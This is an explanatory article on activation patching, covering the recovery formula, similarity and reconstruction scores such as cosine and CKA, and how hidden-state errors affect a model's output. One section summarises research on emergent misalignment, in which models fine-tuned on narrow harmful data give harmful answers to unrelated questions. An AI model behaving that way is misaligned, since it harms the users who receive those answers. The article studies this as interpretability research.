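# Does similarity between hidden states predict whether patching one in restores a model's behaviour?

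## Hidden states, patching and the measure of recovery

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a language model's internal computation produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model, overwrites some of its internal values partway through with values from another run, and checks how the output changes. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) traces patching back to Vig and colleagues, who in 2020 applied mediation analysis to gender bias in language models, and to Meng and colleagues, who in 2022 used it to locate factual associations in GPT.

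The state patched into a model can be an approximation of a real one. A researcher can compress a hidden state and rebuild it, predict it, or translate it from a different model, then compare the result with the real state using a similarity score, such as cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) or the share of variance explained. A good score means that the two states are similar by that measure, but researchers need a separate measurement to tell whether the substitute has the same effect when the model runs.

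### From tokens to logits

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for teaching these methods to non-experts, reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Llama 3.1. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, which a stack of layers refines. A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position.

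Each layer adds an update to the hidden state:

h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

The update has two parts. Attention brings in information only from the hidden states at the same position and earlier ones. A small network called a multilayer perceptron then works on each position separately. Since every layer adds to a running total, researchers also call the sequence of hidden states at one position the residual stream.

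After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. The margin between two candidate answers, the logit of one minus the logit of the other, is usually enough to track a single behaviour. Each log-probability is the logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so the margin between two single tokens is the same in logits as in log-probabilities.

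"Intermediate" can describe a hidden state's depth in the model, such as layer 16 of 32, or the point in training at which a checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights) was saved. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used four released checkpoints of the open model OLMo 2: the base model, one after supervised fine-tuning (training on example dialogues), one after preference training and one after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The middle two are intermediate checkpoints, and each of the four has its own hidden states at all 32 layers. Kulumba and colleagues varied both depth and training time, patching layer by layer in eight checkpoints of each model, from step 0 to the end of training.

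### Patching between two prompts

The simplest case uses one model and two prompts. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".

1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt. This is the donor run.
2. Store the hidden state at the chosen site, say layer 20 at the token "Tower".
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt without touching anything, and record the margin between "Paris" and "Rome". This is the receiver run.
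4. Run the Colosseum prompt again, and at layer 20 overwrite the hidden state at the matching position with the stored one. The remaining layers carry on from there.
5. Read the margin again.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", the stored state was enough, in that context, to transfer the donor's behaviour. *PatchLens* opens with a demonstration in which such a patch at layer 20 changed the prediction from "Rome" to "Paris".

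Step 4 replaces the receiver's stored value with the donor's and runs all other components unmodified, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) describes for single attention heads. The unmodified components follow their usual rules, but the values of those downstream of the patch can still change because their input is different. The same experiments include two controls: a donor prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and a patch of randomly chosen heads. These controls are needed because a change in the output proves little if any foreign activation would have caused it.

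A patch at one layer also does not remove information that later positions have already taken in from the receiver's own states in the layers below, as they have by layer 16. Laubrock points out that a patch with no effect therefore does not show that the state was irrelevant to the answer.

### Patching between two checkpoints

The other arrangement keeps the prompt fixed and changes the weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes standard patching, which needs one model and two inputs, from cross-model patching, which runs a base model and a specialised version of it on the same input and moves activations from one run into the other. The five steps stay the same, but the donor and receiver are now different models.

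Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. Their models had to work out which object was in which box. Llama-7B got 66% of the questions right, and two versions of it fine-tuned on arithmetic got 82%. Patching components from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B improved its performance, which suggests that the models' internal representations were still similar enough for patching to work. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) swaps one whole layer of hidden states between a base model and its preference-tuned version, and measures the margin between two complete responses instead of two tokens.

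Laubrock's experiments are the most useful here because they replace whole hidden states and report the results by layer and position. The models judged whether a German text came from a human or an AI. Laubrock took the margin between the two answers for each text, then computed the sensitivity, d′, with which these margins separated AI texts from human ones. A d′ of zero means chance performance, and a negative d′ means the model ranks the texts the wrong way round. Although d′ describes a set of texts rather than a single text, we can measure how much of a gap in d′ a patch closes just as we would for a margin.

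A patch can run in either direction. One can put states from a model that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it, and see whether the behaviour appears. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) does this with two inputs and calls it a denoising patch: the run on a corrupted input receives activations from the clean run. Or one can put states from the model that lacks the behaviour into the one that has it, and see whether it disappears. It is tempting to treat these as two views of one fact. They can disagree badly. Laubrock also tested whether models could judge negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which the base version of Gemma 3 4B could not do and the post-trained version could. Post-trained states at the statement's tokens closed at most 19% of the gap when they went into the base model. In the opposite direction, the base model's states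 at those tokens brought the post-trained model down from a d′ of 3.42 to 0.09 at layer 11. The post-trained model could not do without good states at those positions, yet supplying them to the base model achieved little. (The base model put only about a fifth of its probability on the two permitted answers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

In all of these experiments, the new state is a real one, which some model computed on some input. An insertion uses a constructed state instead. *Patchscopes* (2024) contains an early example, in which hidden states from one model pass through an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) before they enter a larger model of the same family. At the best combinations of layers, the top-ranked token was correct in up to 70% of cases for the Vicuna models and 80% for Pythia. When a real state fails to transfer a behaviour, the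 failure is evidence about the site or the receiver, but a constructed state may also fail because of how it was constructed.

Some patches replace only part of a hidden state. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) replaced the base model's values with the fine-tuned model's along 16 directions in which the two models differed, creating a vector that neither model had produced. With this patch, the base model reached about 91–94% of the fine-tuned model's performance.

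### The recovery formula

To compare patches we need a common scale. Let m be the readout, usually a margin. Recovery is the share of the gap between receiver and donor that the patch closes:

R = (m_patched − m_receiver) / (m_donor − m_receiver)

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, used this formula for pairs of fine-tuned models given identical input, but they patched the outputs of single modules rather than whole hidden states. The models had to report whether fine-tuning had made them safer or riskier, and m was the log-probability of the first token of "safer" minus that of the first token of "riskier". The researchers ran every patch in both directions and averaged the two results, which gives a single number but hides any disagreement between the directions, like the one Gemma showed.

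Some invented margins show how R behaves:

| Case | Receiver | Donor | Patched | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the gap closed | −2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overshoot | −2 | 4 | 5.5 | 1.25 |
| Wrong direction | −2 | 4 | −3.5 | −0.25 |
| Small gap, shift of +0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Small gap, shift of −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | −2 |

R can validly be above 1 or below 0, because a patched model's score need not lie between those of the two original models. In Laubrock's tests on textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus (an open model with 8 billion parameters) had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. Patching the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at layer 12, at the positions after the text, lowered the base model's d′ to −0.48. R is about 1.9, since the patch lowered d′ by nearly twice as much as fine-tuning had. With a prompt that put the question first, the base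 model had a d′ of 0.36 and the fine-tuned model −0.19. A patch at the question's tokens raised the base model's d′ to 0.55, away from the fine-tuned model's score, so R is about −0.35.

The last two rows of the table are more worrying because they combine modest shifts with a tiny denominator, which makes the results look dramatic. This can easily happen with real data. On a set of plain factual statements, OLMo 2 scored 1.78 before fine-tuning and 1.74 after it, a gap of 0.04. Any disturbance of 0.08 would change R by 2, and Laubrock saw one that size when he combined the lower layers of one checkpoint with the upper layers of the other. R is almost uninformative in such a case because there was hardly any behaviour to recover.

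Averaging R across prompts makes the instability caused by small gaps worse. If two prompts each have a gap of 6 and an R of 0.5, and a third has a gap of 0.1 and an R of 3, the mean R is 1.33, which suggests that the patch overshoots. Dividing the sum of the shifts by the sum of the gaps gives 0.52. Kulumba and colleagues, who credit the percentage form of the formula to Meng and colleagues, ran into this instability and used a cruder measure for their main results, the fraction of cases in which the patched model still ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. This fraction always lies between 0 and 1, but it doesn't reflect the size of the margin between the candidates. Researchers can also exclude prompts whose gap falls below a minimum, provided they set that minimum before looking at the results.

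Recovery percentages also depend on their denominator. The 91–94% in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* is a share of the fine-tuned model's performance, not of the gap between receiver and donor. If a receiver scores 36% and a donor 80%, the unpatched receiver already has 45% of the donor's performance, even though its R is zero.

### The true-state ceiling

If the donor and receiver are the same model run on two prompts of equal length, replacing the hidden states at every position of a layer with the donor's makes R exactly 1. The remaining layers have the same weights and now receive the same input, so they must produce the donor's output. This is why patches at the last layer can succeed trivially. Patching becomes informative when it replaces only some of the layer's hidden states.

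When the donor and receiver are different checkpoints, even a perfect copy of the donor's states at every position may not fully restore its behaviour. If the states are patched in at layer 16, the receiver still processes them with its own layers from 17 onwards, which training has made different from the donor's. Laubrock patched the base Apertus model's real states into the fine-tuned model at all positions, at layers 24 to 32. This raised the fine-tuned model from −0.04 to between 0.24 and 0.37, against the donor's 0.43, a recovery of roughly 60% to 87%. After layer 32, the last layer, only the final rescaling and the unembedding remain, and Laubrock notes that these also differ between the two checkpoints.

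The true-state ceiling is the recovery achieved by patching in the donor's real state, and any constructed state at the same site should be compared with it. For example, if a predicted state reaches an R of 0.48 and the real state reaches only 0.60, the prediction has achieved 80% of the recovery a perfect copy would have, and most of the shortfall from full recovery comes from the receiver's later layers. Without the ceiling, we couldn't distinguish this case from one where the prediction lost half of what mattered.

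The ceiling is not a strict limit. In the same Apertus model, base states at only the positions after the text gave values of 0.41 to 0.61 at layers 14 to 20, some well above the donor's own value. A constructed state can also score higher than the real one if its error happens to push the margin in the right direction. Its recovery would then be high even though it was not a faithful copy.

Each insertion yields two numbers. The similarity score compares the inserted state with the donor's real state before the later layers run, and recovery compares the outputs after they run. Perfect similarity does not guarantee full recovery, since in the Apertus result a copy with perfect similarity recovered as little as 60% of the gap. Higher similarity could still go with higher recovery across many patches, which would be enough for many practical purposes.

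## What similarity and reconstruction scores measure

A receiver's later layers use the inserted vector's actual length and coordinates. A similarity score compares that vector with the donor's real state in a single number, and each score leaves out different information. Below, h is the donor's real state and ĥ is the constructed state that replaces it.

### Scoring one state

The formula for cosine similarity is

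cos(h, ĥ) = (h · ĥ) / (‖h‖ ‖ĥ‖)

Here h · ĥ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The score doesn't depend on length, so a copy of h shrunk to a tenth of its length still scores 1. In most current models, though, the shrunk copy would affect later layers differently, because each layer normalises its input before computing an update. The updates therefore keep roughly their usual size but are added to a running total that is ten times too small.

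The cosine also rises when all hidden states share a large common component, as they often do. Suppose every state is the sum of a shared vector of length 9 and an individual vector of length 3, all at right angles to one another. Two states from unrelated prompts then have a cosine of 81/90, or 0.9, even though they share only the common vector.

Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences over the d coordinates:

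MSE = ‖h − ĥ‖² / d

MSE is sensitive to errors in length, direction and mean, and it weights errors of the same size equally, whatever their direction in activation space. It has no natural scale, so an MSE of 0.5 could be negligible at a layer with large activations and severe at a layer with small ones.

The two scores are linked by the law of cosines:

‖h − ĥ‖² = ‖h‖² + ‖ĥ‖² − 2 ‖h‖ ‖ĥ‖ cos(h, ĥ)

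If both states have the same length, the error is √(2(1 − cos)) times that length. The error grows quickly as the cosine drops below 1, reaching 14% of the state's length at a cosine of 0.99 and 45% at 0.9.

### Scoring a set of states

Variance explained compares the total squared error over many inputs with the total variation in the real states:

VE = 1 − Σ‖hᵢ − ĥᵢ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ − h̄‖²

Most papers write this as R², which is unrelated to the recovery R. The vector h̄ is the mean of the real states, so a method that always predicts the mean scores 0. Some researchers leave h̄ out, which also gives a method credit for reproducing the shared component. In the example with lengths 9 and 3, inserting the shared vector every time would score about 0 with the mean subtracted and 0.9 without. A method that does worse than the mean gets a negative score, and there is no lower limit. *Geometry-aware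 similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) notes that a version that first rotates one set of states to fit the other has no lower limit either.

A related score allows a linear map between two sets of hidden states before comparing them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) defines it as the share of variance in one set explained by the best linear fit from the other. A high score means that the second set contains the first set's information in linear form, but patching in the second set unchanged might still not work.

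The same paper introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a way of comparing networks. Let each row of X be one model's state for one input, let each row of Y be the other model's state for the same input, and subtract the mean from every column. Then linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the length of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. There is an easier way to picture it. For each model, make a table of the dot products between every pair of inputs, then take the cosine between the two tables.

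Rotating all of one model's states does not change these dot products, so it does not change CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because two networks trained from different random starts need not store the same feature in the same coordinate. In ten image networks of identical design, linear CKA matched a layer to its counterpart in another network 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the linear fit. The same property is a problem for patching, because if all of the donor's states were randomly rotated, their CKA with the originals would be exactly 1, but the receiver could not use the rotated states sensibly.

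| Score | Changes to the constructed states that leave it unaltered | Where most of the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Rescaling | The largest components, including any shared mean |
| Mean squared error | None in general | The directions with the largest errors |
| Variance explained | None in general | The directions in which the real states vary most |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, rescaling by one common factor, adding a constant vector | The same high-variance directions, even more strongly |

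An example with two uncorrelated directions, one with a variance of 99 and the other with a variance of 1, illustrates the last column of the table. Constructed states that reproduce the first direction perfectly and omit the second have a VE of 0.99 and a CKA of 0.99995. CKA is higher because, as Kornblith and colleagues show, it weights each match between directions by the product of their variances in the two models. When both models have the same variances, the first direction counts 9,801 times as much as the second in CKA and 99 times as much in VE. Both scores are therefore close to perfect even if the behaviour depends on the second direction, which the constructed states omit.

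### Early tests against behaviour

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argued in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore the rest. In one test, they deleted principal components (directions of variation ordered by variance) from the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, starting with the smallest. They counted a measure as detecting the damage once it gave a larger difference between the original and altered layers than between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds.

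CKA detected the damage only after 97% of the components had been removed. By then, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, had dropped from 80% to 63% accuracy at judging a sentence's sentiment, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes, which rotates one set of states to fit the other and measures the remaining distance, detected the damage after about 85% of the components had been removed and accuracy had fallen to 70%.

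Ding and colleagues then measured the rank correlation between dissimilarity and differences in performance for many sets of models. CKA did best of the three main measures when the states came from different layers of BERT, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.91 on two probing tasks. Correlations were much lower for models that differed less. Across 100 copies of BERT that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, the correlation with accuracy on HANS, a test for reliance on superficial word overlap, was 0.46 for CKA and 0.55 for Procrustes. When both the pretraining and the fine-tuning seed varied, no measure had a correlation above 0.25 on either of two further stress tests. The researchers suggest that smaller differences in accuracy may be one reason.

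These results are a reason to worry about ranking constructed states that all have a cosine above 0.95, since that is more like comparing seeds than comparing layers. But they are only indirect evidence about patching, because Ding and colleagues didn't insert any of the altered states into a running network. Probe accuracy indicates what information a state contains, and the stress tests measured whole models.

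The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a benchmark called ReSi, which compares the scores from over 20 similarity measures with differences in models' accuracy and predictions. It also reports that researchers could alter several layers to set the CKA between them to chosen values while barely changing the models' outputs. A low CKA therefore doesn't prove that models behave differently. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that a variant of CKA could differ considerably from the results of model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. It adds that CKA values have no intuitive meaning.

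### Copying the base state

Most of a hidden state is the same across checkpoints of one model, so a reconstruction can get a high similarity score by reproducing the part that training didn't change.

Suppose the base model's state has length 10, and training adds a change of length 1 at right angles to it. The trained state then has a length of √(10² + 1²) = √101, or about 10.05. Now "reconstruct" the trained state by copying the base state unchanged. The cosine is

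10² / (10 × √101) = 0.995

This score looks excellent, but the copy contains none of the change. If the new behaviour depends on that change, recovery is exactly zero, because patching in the copy amounts to patching the base model with its own state.

A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.97 can still have a large error. If it has the same length as the trained state, its error is √0.06, or 24.5%, of that length. The length is about 10, so the error is about 2.45, nearly two and a half times as long as the change we wanted to reconstruct. Adjusting the reconstruction's length hardly helps, since the smallest possible error at this cosine is 24.3% of the trained state's length.

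The remedy is to score the change alone. The real change is h_trained − h_base, and the reconstructed change is ĥ − h_base. When we subtract one from the other, h_base cancels and leaves the same error as before, h_trained − ĥ. Only the yardstick is different. The change-relative score is

C = 1 − ‖h_trained − ĥ‖² / ‖h_trained − h_base‖²

For a set of states, we sum the numerators and denominators separately before dividing, for the same reason as with recovery. C is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for a copy of the base state. The whole-state score in the table below uses the same squared error but divides it by the full squared length of the trained state.

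| Inserted state | Cosine | Length of error | Whole-state score | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base state, copied | 0.995 | 1.00 | 0.990 | 0 |
| Base state plus half the change | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.998 | 0.75 |
| Same length as the trained state, cosine 0.97 | 0.970 | 2.46 | 0.940 | −5.06 |
| Trained state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squared length of the trained state is 101 times the squared length of the change, so C falls short of 1 by 101 times as much as the whole-state score does. A reconstruction of the right length would need a cosine of about 0.9995 to reach a C of 0.9. Cosines reported to two decimal places would not distinguish such a reconstruction from a copy of the base state.

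Because C uses squared errors, a reconstruction that contains half of the change scores 0.75 rather than 0.5. A negative C doesn't guarantee that a patch will fail. The state with a cosine of 0.97 could contain the entire change plus an error in an unrelated direction, and the effect of that error depends on how the later layers respond to that direction. But its C of −5.06 shows that it is much further from its target than the base state was, which can't be seen from the cosine alone.

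### High cosine after fine-tuning

Real models can closely resemble this example. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) starts from Gemma 3 1B IT, a small open model that already follows instructions. Chopra fine-tuned a separate copy on each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. The first three used 2,000 training examples each and the last used 50. Chopra ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same held-out texts and averaged the cosine similarity between their hidden states over all tokens, at layers 7, 13 and 22 of 26.

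He also passed both sets of states through sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. People can interpret many of these features. Google had trained these autoencoders on the original model, and Chopra kept them fixed. The table shows the results at the end of training for the largest dictionary, which has about 262,000 features.

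| Task | Hidden states, layer 7 | Hidden states, layer 22 | Sparse features, layer 7 | Sparse features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

(The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the lowest figure, where its table of results has 0.557.)

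Chopra reads the high cosines between original and fine-tuned hidden states as a sign that fine-tuning leaves the geometry of the states largely undisturbed while the underlying features diverge. The cosines seem to be weak evidence for the first claim. At layer 22 on MultiNLI, the cosine is 0.960, which means that the states moved by about 28% of their length, if that length stayed the same. This isn't a small change. Copying the original model's state would also score 0.960 as a "reconstruction" of the fine-tuned state, so a method that predicts the fine-tuned state with a cosine of 0.96 does no better on this measure than copying.

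The fall in the feature scores is harder to interpret. Each feature in these autoencoders is off until its input passes a threshold, so a modest shift in the inputs can switch many features on or off. Chopra doesn't report how a random change of the same size would have affected the features. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall comes from what the model learned in fine-tuning and how much any disturbance would have caused. The experiment also covers only one small model, and a change in features is not itself a change in behaviour.

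He also subtracted the average change and split the remaining differences between the models into principal components. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 79% of the remaining variance for MultiNLI and 68% for GSM8K. At layer 22, the largest direction accounted for only 33% and 17%. A reconstruction that captured only the average change and this one direction would therefore get a good change-relative score at layer 7. Scoring the change removes the advantage of copying the base state, but large directions still count for more than small ones, and the large ones may not be the relevant ones. At layer 22, in each of the four tasks, a language model classified at least half of the dictionary features that pointed along the largest directions as having descriptions unrelated to the training task.

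### Reconstructing the change itself

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) works with the differences directly. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or risky financial advice, to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper examines whether fine-tuning moves the hidden states for unrelated prompts in the same directions as it moves those for the training prompts.

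They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and recorded hidden states before and after fine-tuning, on the prompts alone. From the changes on the training prompts, they computed a mean and a set of principal components. To reconstruct the change on each evaluation prompt, they subtracted the training mean, kept only the part along the first k components, and added the mean back. They then computed the cosine between this reconstruction and the real change. At the last token of the prompt, the average cosine rose steadily with k and reached about 0.7 to 0.9 with 128 components. It was consistently higher at layer 32 than at layer 64, the last layer.

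These figures look worse than Chopra's but are more informative, because a copy of the base state would contain no change to compare. For a plain projection, the square of the cosine equals C, the share of squared length that the reconstruction captures. Cosines of 0.7 to 0.9 would correspond to a C of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, though the conversion is only approximate here because Zhang and colleagues added back the mean. Still, 128 random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would capture only a few per cent of the squared length.

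Each reconstruction starts from the real change on the evaluation prompt and discards what falls outside the training directions. This shows that the change lies mostly within those directions, but it does not predict the change, because building such a state for an insertion would require already knowing the change.

A second test was closer to a prediction. The researchers added the mean change on the training prompts to the original model's states for the evaluation prompts, and compared the results with the real fine-tuned states. For the copy-the-base baseline, they compared the unchanged original states with the fine-tuned ones. Adding the change brought the states closer to the fine-tuned ones by cosine at layer 32, with some exceptions at layer 64. The researchers didn't run the rest of the model on the shifted states, so we don't know whether those states would have made it misbehave.

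### The same function with different hidden states

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove that simple networks can have similar hidden states but behave differently, and can also behave the same when their hidden states are dissimilar.

A hidden state's effect on the output depends on the weights applied to it. For example, network A multiplies its input by 2 to get a hidden value, then multiplies that by 3 to get its output. Network B multiplies by 3 first and then by 2. Both turn 1 into 6, but A's hidden value is 2 and B's is 3, so patching B's hidden value into A changes A's output to 9. Network C multiplies by 2 and then by 5. It has the same hidden value as A for every input, but it turns 1 into 10.

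Braun and colleagues studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, where the hidden state is h = W₁x and the output is W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden state to Qh but leaves the output the same, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that solves a given task and found that the hidden states can take almost any arrangement, including one where the states for different items form the outline of an elephant.

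If the weights must also be as small as possible, the training data fully determine how similar the hidden states for different inputs are, and those hidden states can vary only by a rotation or reflection. Requiring robustness to noise in the weights has a similar effect, but requiring robustness to noise in the input or good performance on new data is not enough. In simulations, how well one network's hidden states linearly predicted another's depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

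The separation also occurs in nonlinear networks. The researchers trained a network with a standard nonlinearity to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. Its prediction for each image in the training set stayed the same.

Braun and colleagues tested no transformers, so their results about which conditions fix the hidden states may not hold there. The freedom to change hidden states without changing the output does carry over in part. In many transformers, one can rotate every hidden state and adjust each matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream to compensate. The output stays the same if the normalisation depends only on the vector's length, once its learned scaling factors have been merged into the neighbouring matrices. Hidden states can't be stretched arbitrarily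 in the same way, because stretching would affect the normalisation.

How much CKA's invariance to rotation matters depends on where the two models come from. Models trained from separate random initialisations don't share coordinates, so their states need translation before a patch can work. Two checkpoints from the same fine-tuning run, however, start from the same weights. Chopra's cosines of 0.96 and above rule out any large rotation in his models, and Prakash and colleagues could patch fine-tuned activations directly into Llama-7B. For checkpoints this close, invariance to rotation is hardly needed, and the change-relative score is more useful than CKA.

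## How an error in a hidden state reaches the output

The change-relative score measures the size of a reconstruction's error but not its direction. The layers after the patch respond strongly to hidden-state changes in some directions and barely to changes in others, so two errors of the same size can have very different effects on the model's answer.

### The first-order estimate

Let g be the function that turns the hidden state at the patched site into the margin, with the rest of the run unchanged. The inserted state is h + e, where h is the donor's real state and e is the error. A Taylor expansion gives

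g(h + e) ≈ g(h) + ∇g · e + ½ eᵀHe

The gradient ∇g lists how fast the margin changes with each coordinate of the state. H is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how the gradient changes as the state moves. The term ∇g · e is the first-order estimate of the change in the margin. If the error shrinks by half, this term also halves, while the curvature term ½ eᵀHe falls to a quarter of its size. Small errors therefore change the margin mostly through the first-order term, unless they are at right angles to the gradient.

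When the donor and receiver are different checkpoints, g belongs to the receiver, so g(h) is the true-state ceiling expressed as a margin. The error terms describe how far a constructed state's margin is from this ceiling, not from the donor's own margin.

Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, the real state is (10, 1), and the margin is three times the second coordinate. The margin's gradient is (0, 3) everywhere, so there is no curvature. If the base model's state is (10, 0), this is the earlier example in which training adds a change of length 1 at right angles to a state of length 10.

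| Inserted state | Length of error | Cosine | C | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), the real state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (9, 1) | 1 | 0.9999 | 0 | 3 |
| (10, 0) | 1 | 0.995 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 1) | 6 | 0.989 | −35 | 3 |

The states (9, 1) and (10, 0) have errors of equal length and the same change-relative score, but (9, 1) keeps the whole margin and (10, 0) loses all of it. The state (4, 1) is worse than (10, 0) on every score but still gives the right margin.

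Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, so a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient. With 2,048 coordinates, the average absolute cosine between the two is about 0.018. To first order, an error along the gradient therefore moves the margin more than fifty times as far as a typical random error of the same length.

The gradient combines the responses of all the later layers. The residual stream carries the error forward unchanged, and each layer adds its response to the error, so an error e becomes roughly e + Je after one layer, where J is the matrix of that layer's derivatives. The next layer does the same to the result, and attention spreads some of it to later positions. A layer can amplify the error in one direction and cancel it in another. The gradient also depends on the prompt, the site and the choice of margin, so an error that does not change one answer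 may change another.

### Reconstruction errors and random errors

Sparse autoencoders provide a convenient test in real models because they never reconstruct hidden states perfectly. Wes Gurnee, posting as wesg (2024), ran an early version of this test in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*. He replaced hidden states in GPT-2 small with their reconstructions, one layer at a time, over 2 million tokens, and measured the KL divergence between the model's original and new next-token probabilities. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For comparison, he also inserted random vectors at the same distance from the original state.

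The reconstructions caused 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors. Shortening the original state to the reconstruction's length had almost no effect, so autoencoders' tendency to make states too short didn't cause the gap. The ratio fell to between 0.9 and 1.7 when he reconstructed the outputs of attention layers instead of whole hidden states. The gap also varied a lot from token to token. At one position he examined closely, many reconstructions did about as much damage as random vectors, and others did far more.

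At the time, this looked like a defect of sparse autoencoders, though he also listed a less interesting explanation. If half of the dimensions of a model's activation space don't affect its output, half of a random error's squared length has no effect, whereas a reconstruction error may lie mostly in the dimensions that do affect the output. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows that KL grows with the square of the change in the logits when that change is small. Removing half of the squared length would then roughly halve the KL, which would be enough to explain a ratio of 2.

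Lee and Heimersheim (2024) tested this explanation in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. They reproduced the gap with random errors equally likely to point in any direction. They then tried errors along the difference between two real hidden states, or between two random vectors with the same covariance as real ones. The average KL from these errors was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6 it was nearly the same, but the match varied considerably between layers. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) similarly remarks that random vectors are a poor substitute for a language model's activations.

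The 2024 result is still good evidence that an error's direction matters, though it no longer shows that autoencoders make unusually harmful errors. Errors of the same length differed several-fold in their effects, depending on whether they pointed in directions in which real states vary. A method that predicts or translates hidden states will probably make errors in those directions too, so its errors would look surprisingly harmful when compared with uniformly random noise.

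The size of an error can still help predict its effect on the output. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), squared error and KL followed a clean power law across autoencoders that differed only in size and had the same number of active features. Among similar reconstructions from one method, a smaller error probably means a smaller effect. The relationship changed between methods, though. The paper's preferred design improved the language model's loss by more than its improvement in squared error would suggest.

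The paper also shows that a reconstruction can score a high percentage and still make the model much worse. Setting the activations to zero increased GPT-4's loss, and replacing them with the largest autoencoder's reconstruction avoided 98.2% of that increase. The remaining 1.8% was enough to raise GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

### Splitting an error by the gradient

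Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, divided an autoencoder's error according to the gradient and tested the two parts separately. For each token, their autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at whichever of layers 3 to 11 has the largest estimated influence on the prediction. They measured cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token (lower is better).

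The researchers took the part of each state that the reconstruction left out and split it into a component along the gradient of the correct token's log-probability and a component perpendicular to it. They then added each component back to the reconstruction.

| Inserted state | Cross-entropy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 | |
| Reconstruction plus the parallel component | 3.667 | −0.111 |
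| Reconstruction plus the perpendicular component | 4.108 | +0.330 |

The perpendicular component changed the cross-entropy three times as much as the parallel one, although the first-order estimate of its effect was zero.

The average absolute cosine between the omitted part and the gradient was 0.0103, less than the 0.0176 expected by chance, so the parallel component was only about 1% as long as the omitted part. Per unit of length, it had roughly thirty times the effect of the perpendicular component, so the gradient did identify a very sensitive direction. But the perpendicular component was so much longer that its total effect was larger.

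The first-order estimate failed because the error was too large. The squared error was about 24% of the squared length of the normalised state, so the error was about half as long as the state. Over that distance, the gradient at the starting point does not reliably predict what the later layers will do.

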